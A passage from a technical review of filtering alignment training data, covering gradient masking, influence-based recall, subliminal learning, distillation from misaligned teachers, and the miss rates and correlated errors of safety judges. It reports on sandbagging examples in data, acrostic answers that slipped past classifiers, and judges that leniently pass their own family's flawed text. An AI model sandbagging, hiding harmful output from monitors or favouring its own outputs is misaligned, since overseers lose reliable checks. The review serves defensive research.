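The gradient masking in the table keeps flagged text in training but limits which parts of the model it can change. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer of the network. In the Spanish experiment, this is one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. Text that the classifier flags as Spanish can change only the reserved part. Some of the text known to be English trains the model with that part switched off, so that the model learns to do without it. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers delete the reserved part.

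Spanish stories that the filter misses go into the remaining text and could change any part of the network, but they mostly change the reserved part because it already handles Spanish. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly unlabelled stories in each language affected each part of a trained network. Deleting the reserved part then removes most of what the model learned from the missed stories.

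When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, a model trained with gradient masking knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. To do as well, a plain filter could miss only about 0.13% of the Spanish. The proportion that leaked through was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

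The researchers also compared the two methods across a grid of simulated classifiers with different true-positive rates (recall) and false-positive rates. Gradient masking left the model with less Spanish than plain filtering did at essentially every recall below 100%, especially between 40% and 80%. But the gradient-masked model's English was worse across most of the grid, particularly when the classifier was accurate. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, that model's final English was about as good as the plainly filtered model's after 80% of training.

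The grid shows the difference between the methods at each point, so it doesn't show how much a given false-positive rate harms plain filtering. Part of that harm comes from the experiment's design, because each model trained on its data only once, so every English story the plain filter wrongly removed also shortened training.

### Missed flaws and false alarms in behaviour data

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested filter errors on behaviour in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, a study of inoculation prompting. In this method, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples and removes the instruction at deployment. The model should learn to link the behaviour to the instruction and not show it unprompted.

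In the stratified version, a filter picks out a small set of examples that it rates as clean with high confidence. These appear with varied ordinary prompts, and the developer repeats them until they make up a quarter of training. All the other examples include the instruction. A missed flaw is therefore a flawed example in the clean set, and a false alarm is a clean example that includes the instruction.

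The researchers ran the test on six combinations of model, wanted trait and unwanted trait. In one, Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer in French from responses that were also all in capitals. In another, Llama 3.1-70B learned to give conditional guidance from responses that also contained dangerous medical advice. Every flawed response had a clean version, so the researchers could introduce errors by swapping one for the other. They scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the unwanted trait appeared when the prompt didn't ask for it. The table gives averages over the six combinations, with three training runs each.

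| Error rate | Missed flaws only | False alarms only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 | 52.1 |

Missed flaws made the unwanted trait much stronger, while false alarms slightly weakened it. The difference was even larger per example. At the 5% rate, the missed flaws were about a dozen responses, each repeated five times, which filled 60 of roughly 5,000 training positions and raised the trait score by more than seven points. At the 50% rate, false alarms changed nearly 1,900 positions and lowered the score by about two points. Missed flaws at the 50% rate raised the score in all six combinations, by 25 to 46 points.

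Each of the first five percentage points of missed flaws raised the score by about 1.5 points, and each later one raised it by 0.6 to 0.7. This result, which comes from the behaviour of fine-tuned models, is a milder version of the pattern in Rathi and Radford's medical filter.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues use "false-negative rate" for the flawed share of the clean set, which is called the residual share here. The corresponding miss rate is far lower because 95% of the original examples were flawed. By the odds formula, a filter that kept every clean example would leave a set that was 5% flawed if it missed only about 0.3% of the flawed examples, and half flawed if it missed about 5%. A filter with 99.7% recall would therefore still let through enough flawed examples to raise the score by seven points.

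False alarms do so little harm partly because training still uses the wrongly flagged examples, which an ordinary filter would throw away. Further tests suggest that a developer who uses this method can also be very selective about what counts as clean. When the clean set was 5% of the data and the researchers repeated it to fill a quarter of training, the unwanted trait was about as weak as when 25 or 50% of the data consisted of different clean examples. Repetition also helped when the clean set was only 1% of the data, but it multiplies any flaws in the set, so a small set has to be very clean.

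The researchers chose the errors at random and warn that a real classifier may instead regularly miss subtle cases or misjudge particular topics. They also measured only the trait that the flawed examples demonstrated, so the filter-error test doesn't establish whether a dozen missed examples of dangerous medical advice would also cause emergent misalignment.

### From knowledge to conduct

The medical, Spanish and biology experiments are a poor guide to how much recall a filter for behaviour needs. A model can learn Spanish only from Spanish text, so a good enough filter can bring its Spanish close to zero. But a pretrained model has already read about fraud and deception, and flawed examples in later training mainly affect when it engages in them. The knowledge experiments therefore overstate what filtering can achieve. In another respect they may understate it, because sound answers directly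 oppose flawed answers to similar questions, while English stories don't undo what a model learned from Spanish ones.

Rathi and Radford describe a related difference between medicine and toxicity. A model trained with token filtering can learn to refuse medical questions by noticing terms it has hardly seen. After the same refusal training, models trained with flagged tokens replaced by a marker refused these questions about twice as often as unfiltered models. Toxic text uses ordinary words in a harmful way, so a model can't identify it by unfamiliar words. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues also ask whether filtering works against every type of harmful behaviour.

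For the same reason, the 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering has no obvious counterpart when the filter targets conduct. A classifier can pick out the name of a drug, but the answer about condensation on a car's gauges contains no offending word to remove. The judge has to reject the whole answer. That is closer to document filtering, which achieved only about a 30-fold slowdown.

Document-level classifiers also learned less well from poor labels than token-level ones did. When Rathi and Radford trained strong classifiers on labels from weak ones, the token-level classifier outperformed its teacher, but the document-level classifier did worse than its teacher. A developer who trains a classifier for whole conversations on an unreliable judge's verdicts may likewise get one that does worse than the judge. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for misalignment,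 but this is a hypothesis they did not test.

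## Flaws that matter unequally and flaws no single example shows

Recall gives every missed flaw equal weight, however much training on it would change the model, and so does the odds formula. Experimenters usually draw the flawed examples for dose-response curves at random from one pool. The flawed examples that a filter misses are a selected group, and they may do more or less harm than average.

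### Recall weighted by effect

Let *e* be the amount that one flawed example adds to the trained model's rate of bad behaviour. A filter's effect-weighted recall is the share of the total harm that it removes:

effect-weighted recall = (sum of *e* over removed flaws) / (sum of *e* over all flaws)

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 flawed examples, and 100 of them cause 80% of the harm. Each of those 100 causes 0.8% of the total, while each of the other 900 causes about 0.02%. A filter that removes 950 of the 1,000 has 95% recall. If the 50 it misses are all among the 100 most harmful, 50 × 0.8% = 40% of the harm remains, so the effect-weighted recall is only 60%. If the misses are random, about 5% of the harm remains, and if they are all among the other 900, about 1% does.

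The share of harm that remains after filtering equals the miss rate times the ratio of the missed flaws' average effect to the average effect of all flaws. In the bad case this ratio is eight, so a 5% miss rate leaves 40% of the harm. A developer who knew the ratio could divide the allowed miss rate by it. With a base rate of 5% and a tolerated share of 0.1%, the odds formula allows a miss rate of 1.8%. Dividing by eight lowers that to about 0.2%, which raises the required recall from 98.2% to 99.8%.

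This sum assumes that the effects of separate examples add up, which they don't when the dose-response curve rises steeply and then flattens. Researchers can avoid the assumption by training on unfiltered, filtered and clean versions of the data. If the resulting rates of bad behaviour are *U*, *F* and *C*, the effect-weighted recall is (*U* − *F*) / (*U* − *C*). A developer who can do those training runs no longer needs to predict the harm from recall, but comparing this measure with ordinary recall shows how inaccurate such predictions can be.

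### How unequal the effects are

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A judge then classed about 45% of the model's answers to 44 open-ended questions as misaligned.

To find out which examples were responsible, they gave each one an influence score. This estimates how much a chosen behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model to find out. The standard formula is

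influence = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*

Here *φ* measures how readily the model gives misaligned answers, and *ℓ* is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example's text. Each ∇ is a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. *H* describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. The score is positive when learning from the example moves the weights in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. *H* is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC.

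They then tested the scores by removing examples and retraining, with twelve training runs for each condition. Removing a random 20% of the bad advice left the misalignment rate at about 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest influence cut it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Training on only a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced roughly the full rate. When they chose the 5% by score instead, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60%.

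The harm was therefore unequal, but much less so than in the worked example, where the worst flaws were 36 times as harmful as the rest. The comparison is rough because 295 examples were already enough to produce the full effect, and where the curve is flat, large differences between examples can produce only small differences in the rate. Every example in these sets was also bad, whereas the flaws a filter misses are mixed with a much larger number of sound examples. The inequality could be greater at a residual share of 0.1%.

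The examples with the highest influence tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong. One told a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the lowest-influence examples recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced ones. A judge would probably catch the first answer more easily than the second, so for this kind of data a filter's effect-weighted recall could be higher than its ordinary recall. However, wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and the length of an example predicted almost nothing. Training on the low-influence advice alone still produced a misaligned model.

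Influence also depends on the model. Influence rankings from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. For car-maintenance advice, most pairs of different models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Removing examples chosen using another model's scores helped OLMo less than removing those chosen using its own. A filter's effect-weighted recall measured on one model therefore may not hold for another.

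### When a more accurate classifier is not a better filter

Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen flawed example higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and compared their influence score with WildGuard, a public classifier for harmful requests and responses. WildGuard separated the two kinds of advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while the influence score reached 0.917. Yet removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful.

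Part of the explanation is that neither filter removed enough to clean the data. Half of the mixture was bad advice, and each filter removed only a fifth of the mixture. Everything WildGuard removed was bad, as was 96% of what the influence score removed, so both left a dataset with about 38% bad advice. The filters differed mainly in which bad examples they left. If each had removed half the data, WildGuard would have removed nearly all the bad advice, while the influence score would have left a good deal of it. WildGuard would probably have been the better choice here for a developer who needs very little bad advice to remain.

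A high AUC also guarantees a minimum recall at a given false-positive rate. If a filter misses a share *m* of the flaws at a false-positive rate *q*, its AUC can't exceed 1 − *m* × *q*. An AUC of 0.9998 therefore implies a recall of at least 99.6% at a false-positive rate of 5%. An AUC of 0.917 is too low to guarantee any recall at that rate. Both AUCs apply only to data like the test mixture, in which many of the bad answers were blatant.

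### Filters that score effect

Preference data offers a more realistic test, because its flaws can arise without anyone planting them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examined the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 7B with DPO. GPT-4o had graded the responses, which came from 20 language models, and in some pairs it preferred a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused.

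After DPO, the model refused harmful requests in their plain form but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. On 120 such prompts, 7.63% of its responses were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO. Standard safety tests, which use harmful requests without such additions, would probably have missed this.

Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs by comparing the model's activations. They used 150 prompts to find the average difference in activations between a harmful response and a refusal. They then computed the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the direction of the average difference. They compared this probe with a gradient-based influence score and with a language-model judge that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was. The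 table shows the percentage of harmful responses after they removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated DPO.

| Pairs removed | Random | Gradient influence | Judge | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 |

Removing the 3,000 pairs chosen by the judge, under 1% of the data, more than halved the harm, which is good evidence that a small group of pairs in a real training set caused much of it. Removing more pairs by judge brought no further reduction, while removing more by probe did. If the harmful rate before DPO is taken as the clean baseline, removing 30,000 pairs by probe gives an effect-weighted recall of about 63%. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead lowered the harmful rate further, to 1.66%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to about 68%.

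The differences between the better methods are uncertain because retraining alone seems to move the result by around a percentage point. Randomly removing pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%. The study covers one model family and one fault. Its strongest practical finding may be that ranking all the pairs took about $30 of computing with the probe, against $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

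Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, scored training examples by how much they strengthened an internal direction associated with a trait such as "evil", rather than by how much they raised the likelihood of a particular harmful answer. Influence scores based on one answer often pick out training text that merely shares its topic or wording. On four datasets that were half benign and half misaligned, the new score separated the two halves more cleanly than ordinary influence scores did.

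Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could produce a model substantially more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the model scored near 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and about ten times higher after training on the selected subset. Some of this increase must come from removing the sound half of the data, which had counteracted the flawed half, so the increase overstates how much worse the top-ranked examples were. Kowal and colleagues note that recall and AUC, computed from labels, treat examples as equally bad when some are much worse than others.

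Their fastest method ranked examples by activations alone and was about 20 times faster than the influence scores. It worked well when the training topic resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely when the flaws were mistakes in mathematics. It did best on OASST1, a set of conversations written by people, of which 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full set raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3, while fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the method rated safest gave a score of 0.8 and a model that followed instructions equally well. Discarding 95% of the data did no measurable harm, which suggests that a developer can sometimes accept a very high false-positive rate.

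A filter can also start from a prediction about the whole dataset. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model read a dataset and rate how strongly the data would push a model toward each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model turned these ratings into probabilities, and a classifier given the forecast and its reasoning then removed individual examples. The cycle repeated until no predicted risk exceeded the level expected from benign data.

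The first test of the forecast used a labelled mixture that included coding answers with sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). The classifier caught 2% of these answers without the forecast and 21% with it. A more neutral prompt without the forecast caught 9%, so some of the original weakness came from the wording of the instructions.

They then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public set of synthetic chats that had already passed OpenAI's content moderation for fine-tuning. The forecast-based filter removed 244 conversations, and as a control the researchers instead removed 244 at random. The table gives the percentage-point increase in misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning, averaged over 15 kinds of misbehaviour.

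| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based | Random, same size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than the filter, and it did so again in a repeat with an independently selected forecaster. The researchers have no tested explanation for this. On every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the gains over no filtering were less than half a point, which the researchers regard as too small to matter. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filter had no clear advantage over no filtering.

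The filter worked better when the data contained more harmful examples. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, the filter reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron. The results on ordinary UltraChat may be weak mainly because it contained few harmful examples.

The same study shows that AUC can mislead when it pools different kinds of failure. A forecaster that used only the typical frequency of each failure mode, and no information about the dataset, had an AUC of 0.713 overall but 0.5, no better than chance, within any single failure mode. A filter's AUC could be inflated in the same way if flaws are more common in some topics and the filter has mostly learned to recognise the topics.

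### Subliminal learning

Each of these filters scores individual examples. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait even from text in which no example visibly shows it, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of numbers. According to *Mechanist* (2026), a paper on automated research, they then discard badly formatted outputs and any with a possible link to the trait. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest and test whether it has acquired the trait.

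A student trained only on numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. In the same way, students trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher have become misaligned.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a student inherits the trait only sometimes, although researchers have found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and have also shown it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights may face less risk. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the effect in its models.

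Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that it can also occur between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Synthetic alignment data can easily meet both conditions, since it often comes from an earlier version of the model being trained and covers varied prompts.

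A likely mechanism for the transfer also explains why a shared origin matters. An instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. This direction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student with nearly the same internal structure can match those choices by moving in the same direction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number data produced with the direction alone made the student name cats about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing the direction from the training data prevented the transfer.

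*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection. Most of the signal seems to come from a small fraction of tokens, called divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. In principle a filter could remove them, but finding them requires a comparison with teachers that lack the trait or have another one, which a developer can make only for traits it has thought of.

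Other common safeguards may not help much. Transfer has survived paraphrasing, so a rewriting stage doesn't necessarily remove it. Testing for the teacher's exact trait can miss part of the effect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire related traits. Selecting data can also pass on a trait, even if the teacher writes none of the data. In one method, researchers give a model a trait and keep the existing preference pairs that best agree with its probabilities. A judge with a hidden bias might pass it on in a similar way when choosing which examples to keep, though a pass or fail carries much less information than those probabilities.

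### Removing misaligned answers during distillation

In distillation, a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, with or without its text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training a student from the same misaligned teacher. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad response, such as bad medical advice, had made the teacher misaligned. The student started as the original, aligned model and trained on benign prompts.

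In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each point in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers itself and the teacher only scored them. Training lowered the sum of log *s* − log *t* over the answer, where *s* is the probability the student gave to a token it wrote and *t* is the teacher's probability for the same token. This made the student less likely to write tokens to which the teacher gave low probability.

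For the two methods that used the teacher's answers, a Gemini model first removed any answer that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. This filter was deliberately stricter than the final test, which used the usual cut-off of 30 for misalignment. The table gives the average misalignment rates on the test prompts, in per cent.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misaligned teacher | 52.1 | 46.5 |
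| Fine-tuned on filtered answers | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| Off-policy distillation, filtered answers | 39.9 | 36.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 41.2 | 36.5 |

Askin and colleagues suspected that on-policy distillation might simply reinforce the student's occasional misaligned answers. They tested this by having the Gemini judge remove misaligned answers before each update, which left 80–85% of the samples. After three passes through the prompts, the filtered student was as misaligned as the unfiltered one. By the retraining definition, the judge's effect-weighted recall was therefore about zero, regardless of how many misaligned answers it caught.

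The judge may have missed some misaligned answers, and misalignment had stopped rising by the third pass. If a few missed answers were enough to raise it to that level, the final rates would match even though the filter had slowed the change. Experiments with mathematics make this explanation less likely. When the researchers distilled Llama students from misaligned teachers using textbook answers to mathematics problems, which contained no misconduct, the average misalignment rate reached 21.8%, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

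The mathematics result lacks a control student distilled from an aligned teacher on the same problems, so training on mathematics may itself make a model less safe. But when aligned teachers supervised students that were already misaligned, the students returned nearly to the original models' rates, which suggests that distillation alone does little damage.

The data still affected how much misalignment passed to the student. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning on a misaligned teacher's answers to varied prompts gave an average misalignment rate of 57.6%, while fine-tuning on its mathematics answers gave 25.6%, even though the mathematics set had more than six times as many samples. The teacher determined which situations the misalignment appeared in. In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, replacing the source of the answers barely changed the student's average rate, from 52.8% to 51.7%, while replacing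 the teacher cut it to 12.8%.

### Whether such flaws have a recall

If a flawed example is defined as one that shows unwanted behaviour, a set of number lists from a misaligned teacher contains no flawed examples. A filter's recall on that set is undefined because there are no flawed examples to catch. A judge that finds nothing wrong with the lists has made no mistake by this definition, even though a student trained on them may become misaligned.

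Effect-weighted recall remains more useful here because it depends on what training does to the model, not on what a reader sees. But if the effect is spread evenly over the set, no filter can improve on removing examples at random. Removing 90% of the harm would then mean discarding about 90% of the data, and possibly more, since the remainder may still produce most of the effect. If the divergence tokens carry most of the effect, a filter that found them could do far better, but it would have to detect a small part of the data that ordinary judges don't look for.

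A developer can also accept or reject whole generators instead of individual pairs. Xiao and Aranguri got their best result this way, although the flaws in their data were visible in individual pairs. They identified the four source models that contributed the most suspicious responses and removed every pair in which one of those models had written the preferred response. With their best ranking method, the harmful rate fell to 1.17%, lower than after any filtering or relabelling of individual pairs.

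Testing the generator can miss misconduct that appears only with prompts nobody has tried. Developers could also examine the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. A developer could use such a check to reject a trained model, but not to identify which examples to remove.

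## How many flaws judges miss, and how many they miss together

In the worked case with a 5% base rate and a 0.1% tolerated share, the filter has to catch 98.2% of the flaws that are visible in the text. Researchers rarely publish the recall of filters for synthetic alignment data, but they have tested judges and safety classifiers on similar tasks and measured recall from 23% to almost 100%.

### Published miss rates

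*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven public safety classifiers on about 35,000 answers that four Chinese language models gave to harmful requests. The researchers disguised the requests, for example as role-play or translation tasks, and counted an answer as unsafe if it broke an internal safety policy. The table's last column applies the odds formula to the measured rates, assuming a generator with a 5% base rate.

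| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Residual share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
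| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

The best of these classifiers would cut the flawed share from 5% to about 2%, which is still twenty times the limit. PolyGuard rejects so much sound text that using it would raise the flawed share. WildGuard caught fewer than one in four unsafe answers here, though it separated good advice from bad almost perfectly in Paulo and colleagues' test.

A non-adversarial generator would probably be easier to screen. About a quarter of the unsafe answers were acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful message. Generators are unlikely to write these by accident, and all seven classifiers missed most of them. Without the acrostics, YuFeng-XGuard's recall would be roughly 77–84%, which is still far too low. Some of the remaining misses come from differences between policies. For example, the policy counts a faithful translation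 of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe, but a classifier built for another policy could reasonably pass it.

When the requests were not disguised, most classifiers disagreed with the reference labels on fewer than 8% of answers in most categories. But only about 2% of those answers were unsafe, so a classifier that passed everything would have disagreed just as rarely.

*Remembering More, Risking More*, a 2026 study of AI agents that remember earlier tasks, reports much higher recall. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had 95–100% recall and 50–69% precision when a person checked 855 pairs of responses. Among the responses written with memory, the judge raised 112 false alarms and missed only two violations. The precision figures imply that this group contained between about 110 and 250 violations, so the judge wrongly flagged 15–19% of the sound responses. With only two misses among so few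 violations, the true miss rate could be as high as 3–6%, so even this study can't confirm a recall of 98.2%.

How often judges miss a flaw depends at least as much on the kind of flaw as on the judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Subtly wrong advice, which experimenters have used to cause emergent misalignment, is among the harder flaws to spot.

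*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 conversations between users and Replika, an AI companion app. The models sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm or none, with accuracy ranging from 26% to about 85%. Even strong models struggled to identify manipulation and flagged too many harmless conversations.

Their test probably overstates the judges' accuracy. The researchers ran six smaller models on nearly 44,000 conversations and kept only those that at least four of the six had flagged, so harmful conversations that most of the models missed never reached the test. The annotator also revised the labels after seeing the verdicts of the 20 models under test. A developer who builds a test set from flagged examples will also overstate accuracy, because the set will leave out the missed flaws that the developer most needs to count.

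### Judges that grade their own family's text

Developers often use the same model, or closely related models, to write alignment data and to grade it, as Lowet and Kurzeja did with Claude Opus 5. Judges tend to grade text from their own model family leniently.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured something very close to a miss rate. They used requirements that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or a test that code must pass. For each requirement that an answer failed, they asked a judge whether the answer met it. They then divided the judge's rate of wrong passes on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means that the judge misses failures more often in its own answers.

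On the code tests the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while two of the three Gemma models were close to 1. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, at 97%, so it probably missed few of the other models' failures, and even 20 times that rate may be modest. A smaller ratio can matter more if the judge is weaker. For example, a judge with a ratio of 1.8 that misses 10% of other models' flaws misses 18% of its own, so its recall on its own text is 82%.

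Judges are also lenient towards answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open model families choose between answers they had not written themselves. Comparing how much each judge favours its own family would be misleading, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and a Qwen judge that preferred them looked biased even where it was right. The paper instead compared how much different judges supported answers from the same family. In all four families, the judge from that family gave more support than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

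Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. If judges favour text that they find predictable, hiding which model wrote it won't help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this on medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

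The bias varies by model. After controlling for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. A developer who picks the strongest available judge may therefore pick one that favours its own answers, so a judge from a different family than the generator is the safer choice.

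### The arithmetic of two judges

The usual way to catch more flaws is to add judges and drop any example that at least one of them flags. A flaw then reaches the training data only if every judge misses it. If two judges each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of flaws get past both. With a third such judge, only 0.1% would get past all three, and the target of 98.2% recall would be easy to reach.

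Misses are rarely independent, because a flaw that is hard for one judge tends to be hard for another. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and *φ* the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges miss exactly the same flaws. Then

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *φ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If two judges each have miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation *φ*, the share of flaws they both miss is *m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 10% and *φ* = 0.39, this is 1% + 3.5%, or about 4.5%. Adding the second judge cuts the misses by a little more than half, instead of by the nine-tenths expected if their misses were independent.

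The rule also increases false alarms. If their false alarms are independent, two judges that each reject 5% of sound examples together reject almost 10%, and five reject about 23%. Chang, Mao and Qi's two judges for customer-service pairs used this rule and still caught only 60% of the wrong labels.

### Nine judges worth about two

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

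Kohli summarised the panel with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ̄*]

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be as informative as the panel's. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, that number is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding judges with the same average correlation raises it toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, so a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

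All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would achieve.

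Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement about the right answer, since people also disagreed on many items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

The comparison with the best single judge applies to majority voting. If a filter instead rejects an example whenever any judge does, adding a judge can never lower recall, but it may raise recall too little to justify the additional sound examples it wrongly rejects.

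Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges (five open models, each with two styles of prompt) on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten worth 3.51 independent votes.

Neither study gives strong evidence that drawing judges from different model families raises that number. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI judges and 0.435 between the two Meta judges, and it averaged 0.389 across families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. Hossain and colleagues found less correlation within families than between them on one dataset and more on another. A judge from a different family than the generator can avoid leniency towards the generator's text, but it will still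 make many of the same mistakes as the other judges.

Better judges may make more strongly correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91–93% of the time on general preference pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs from a safety dataset, which are closer to alignment data, their average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. If two judges each miss 10% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, 6% of flaws get past both.

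### Errors and misses

Both studies measure the correlation between judges' errors using all errors, on inference and preference tasks. A filter's recall depends only on errors among flawed examples, and the correlation among those errors can be very different.

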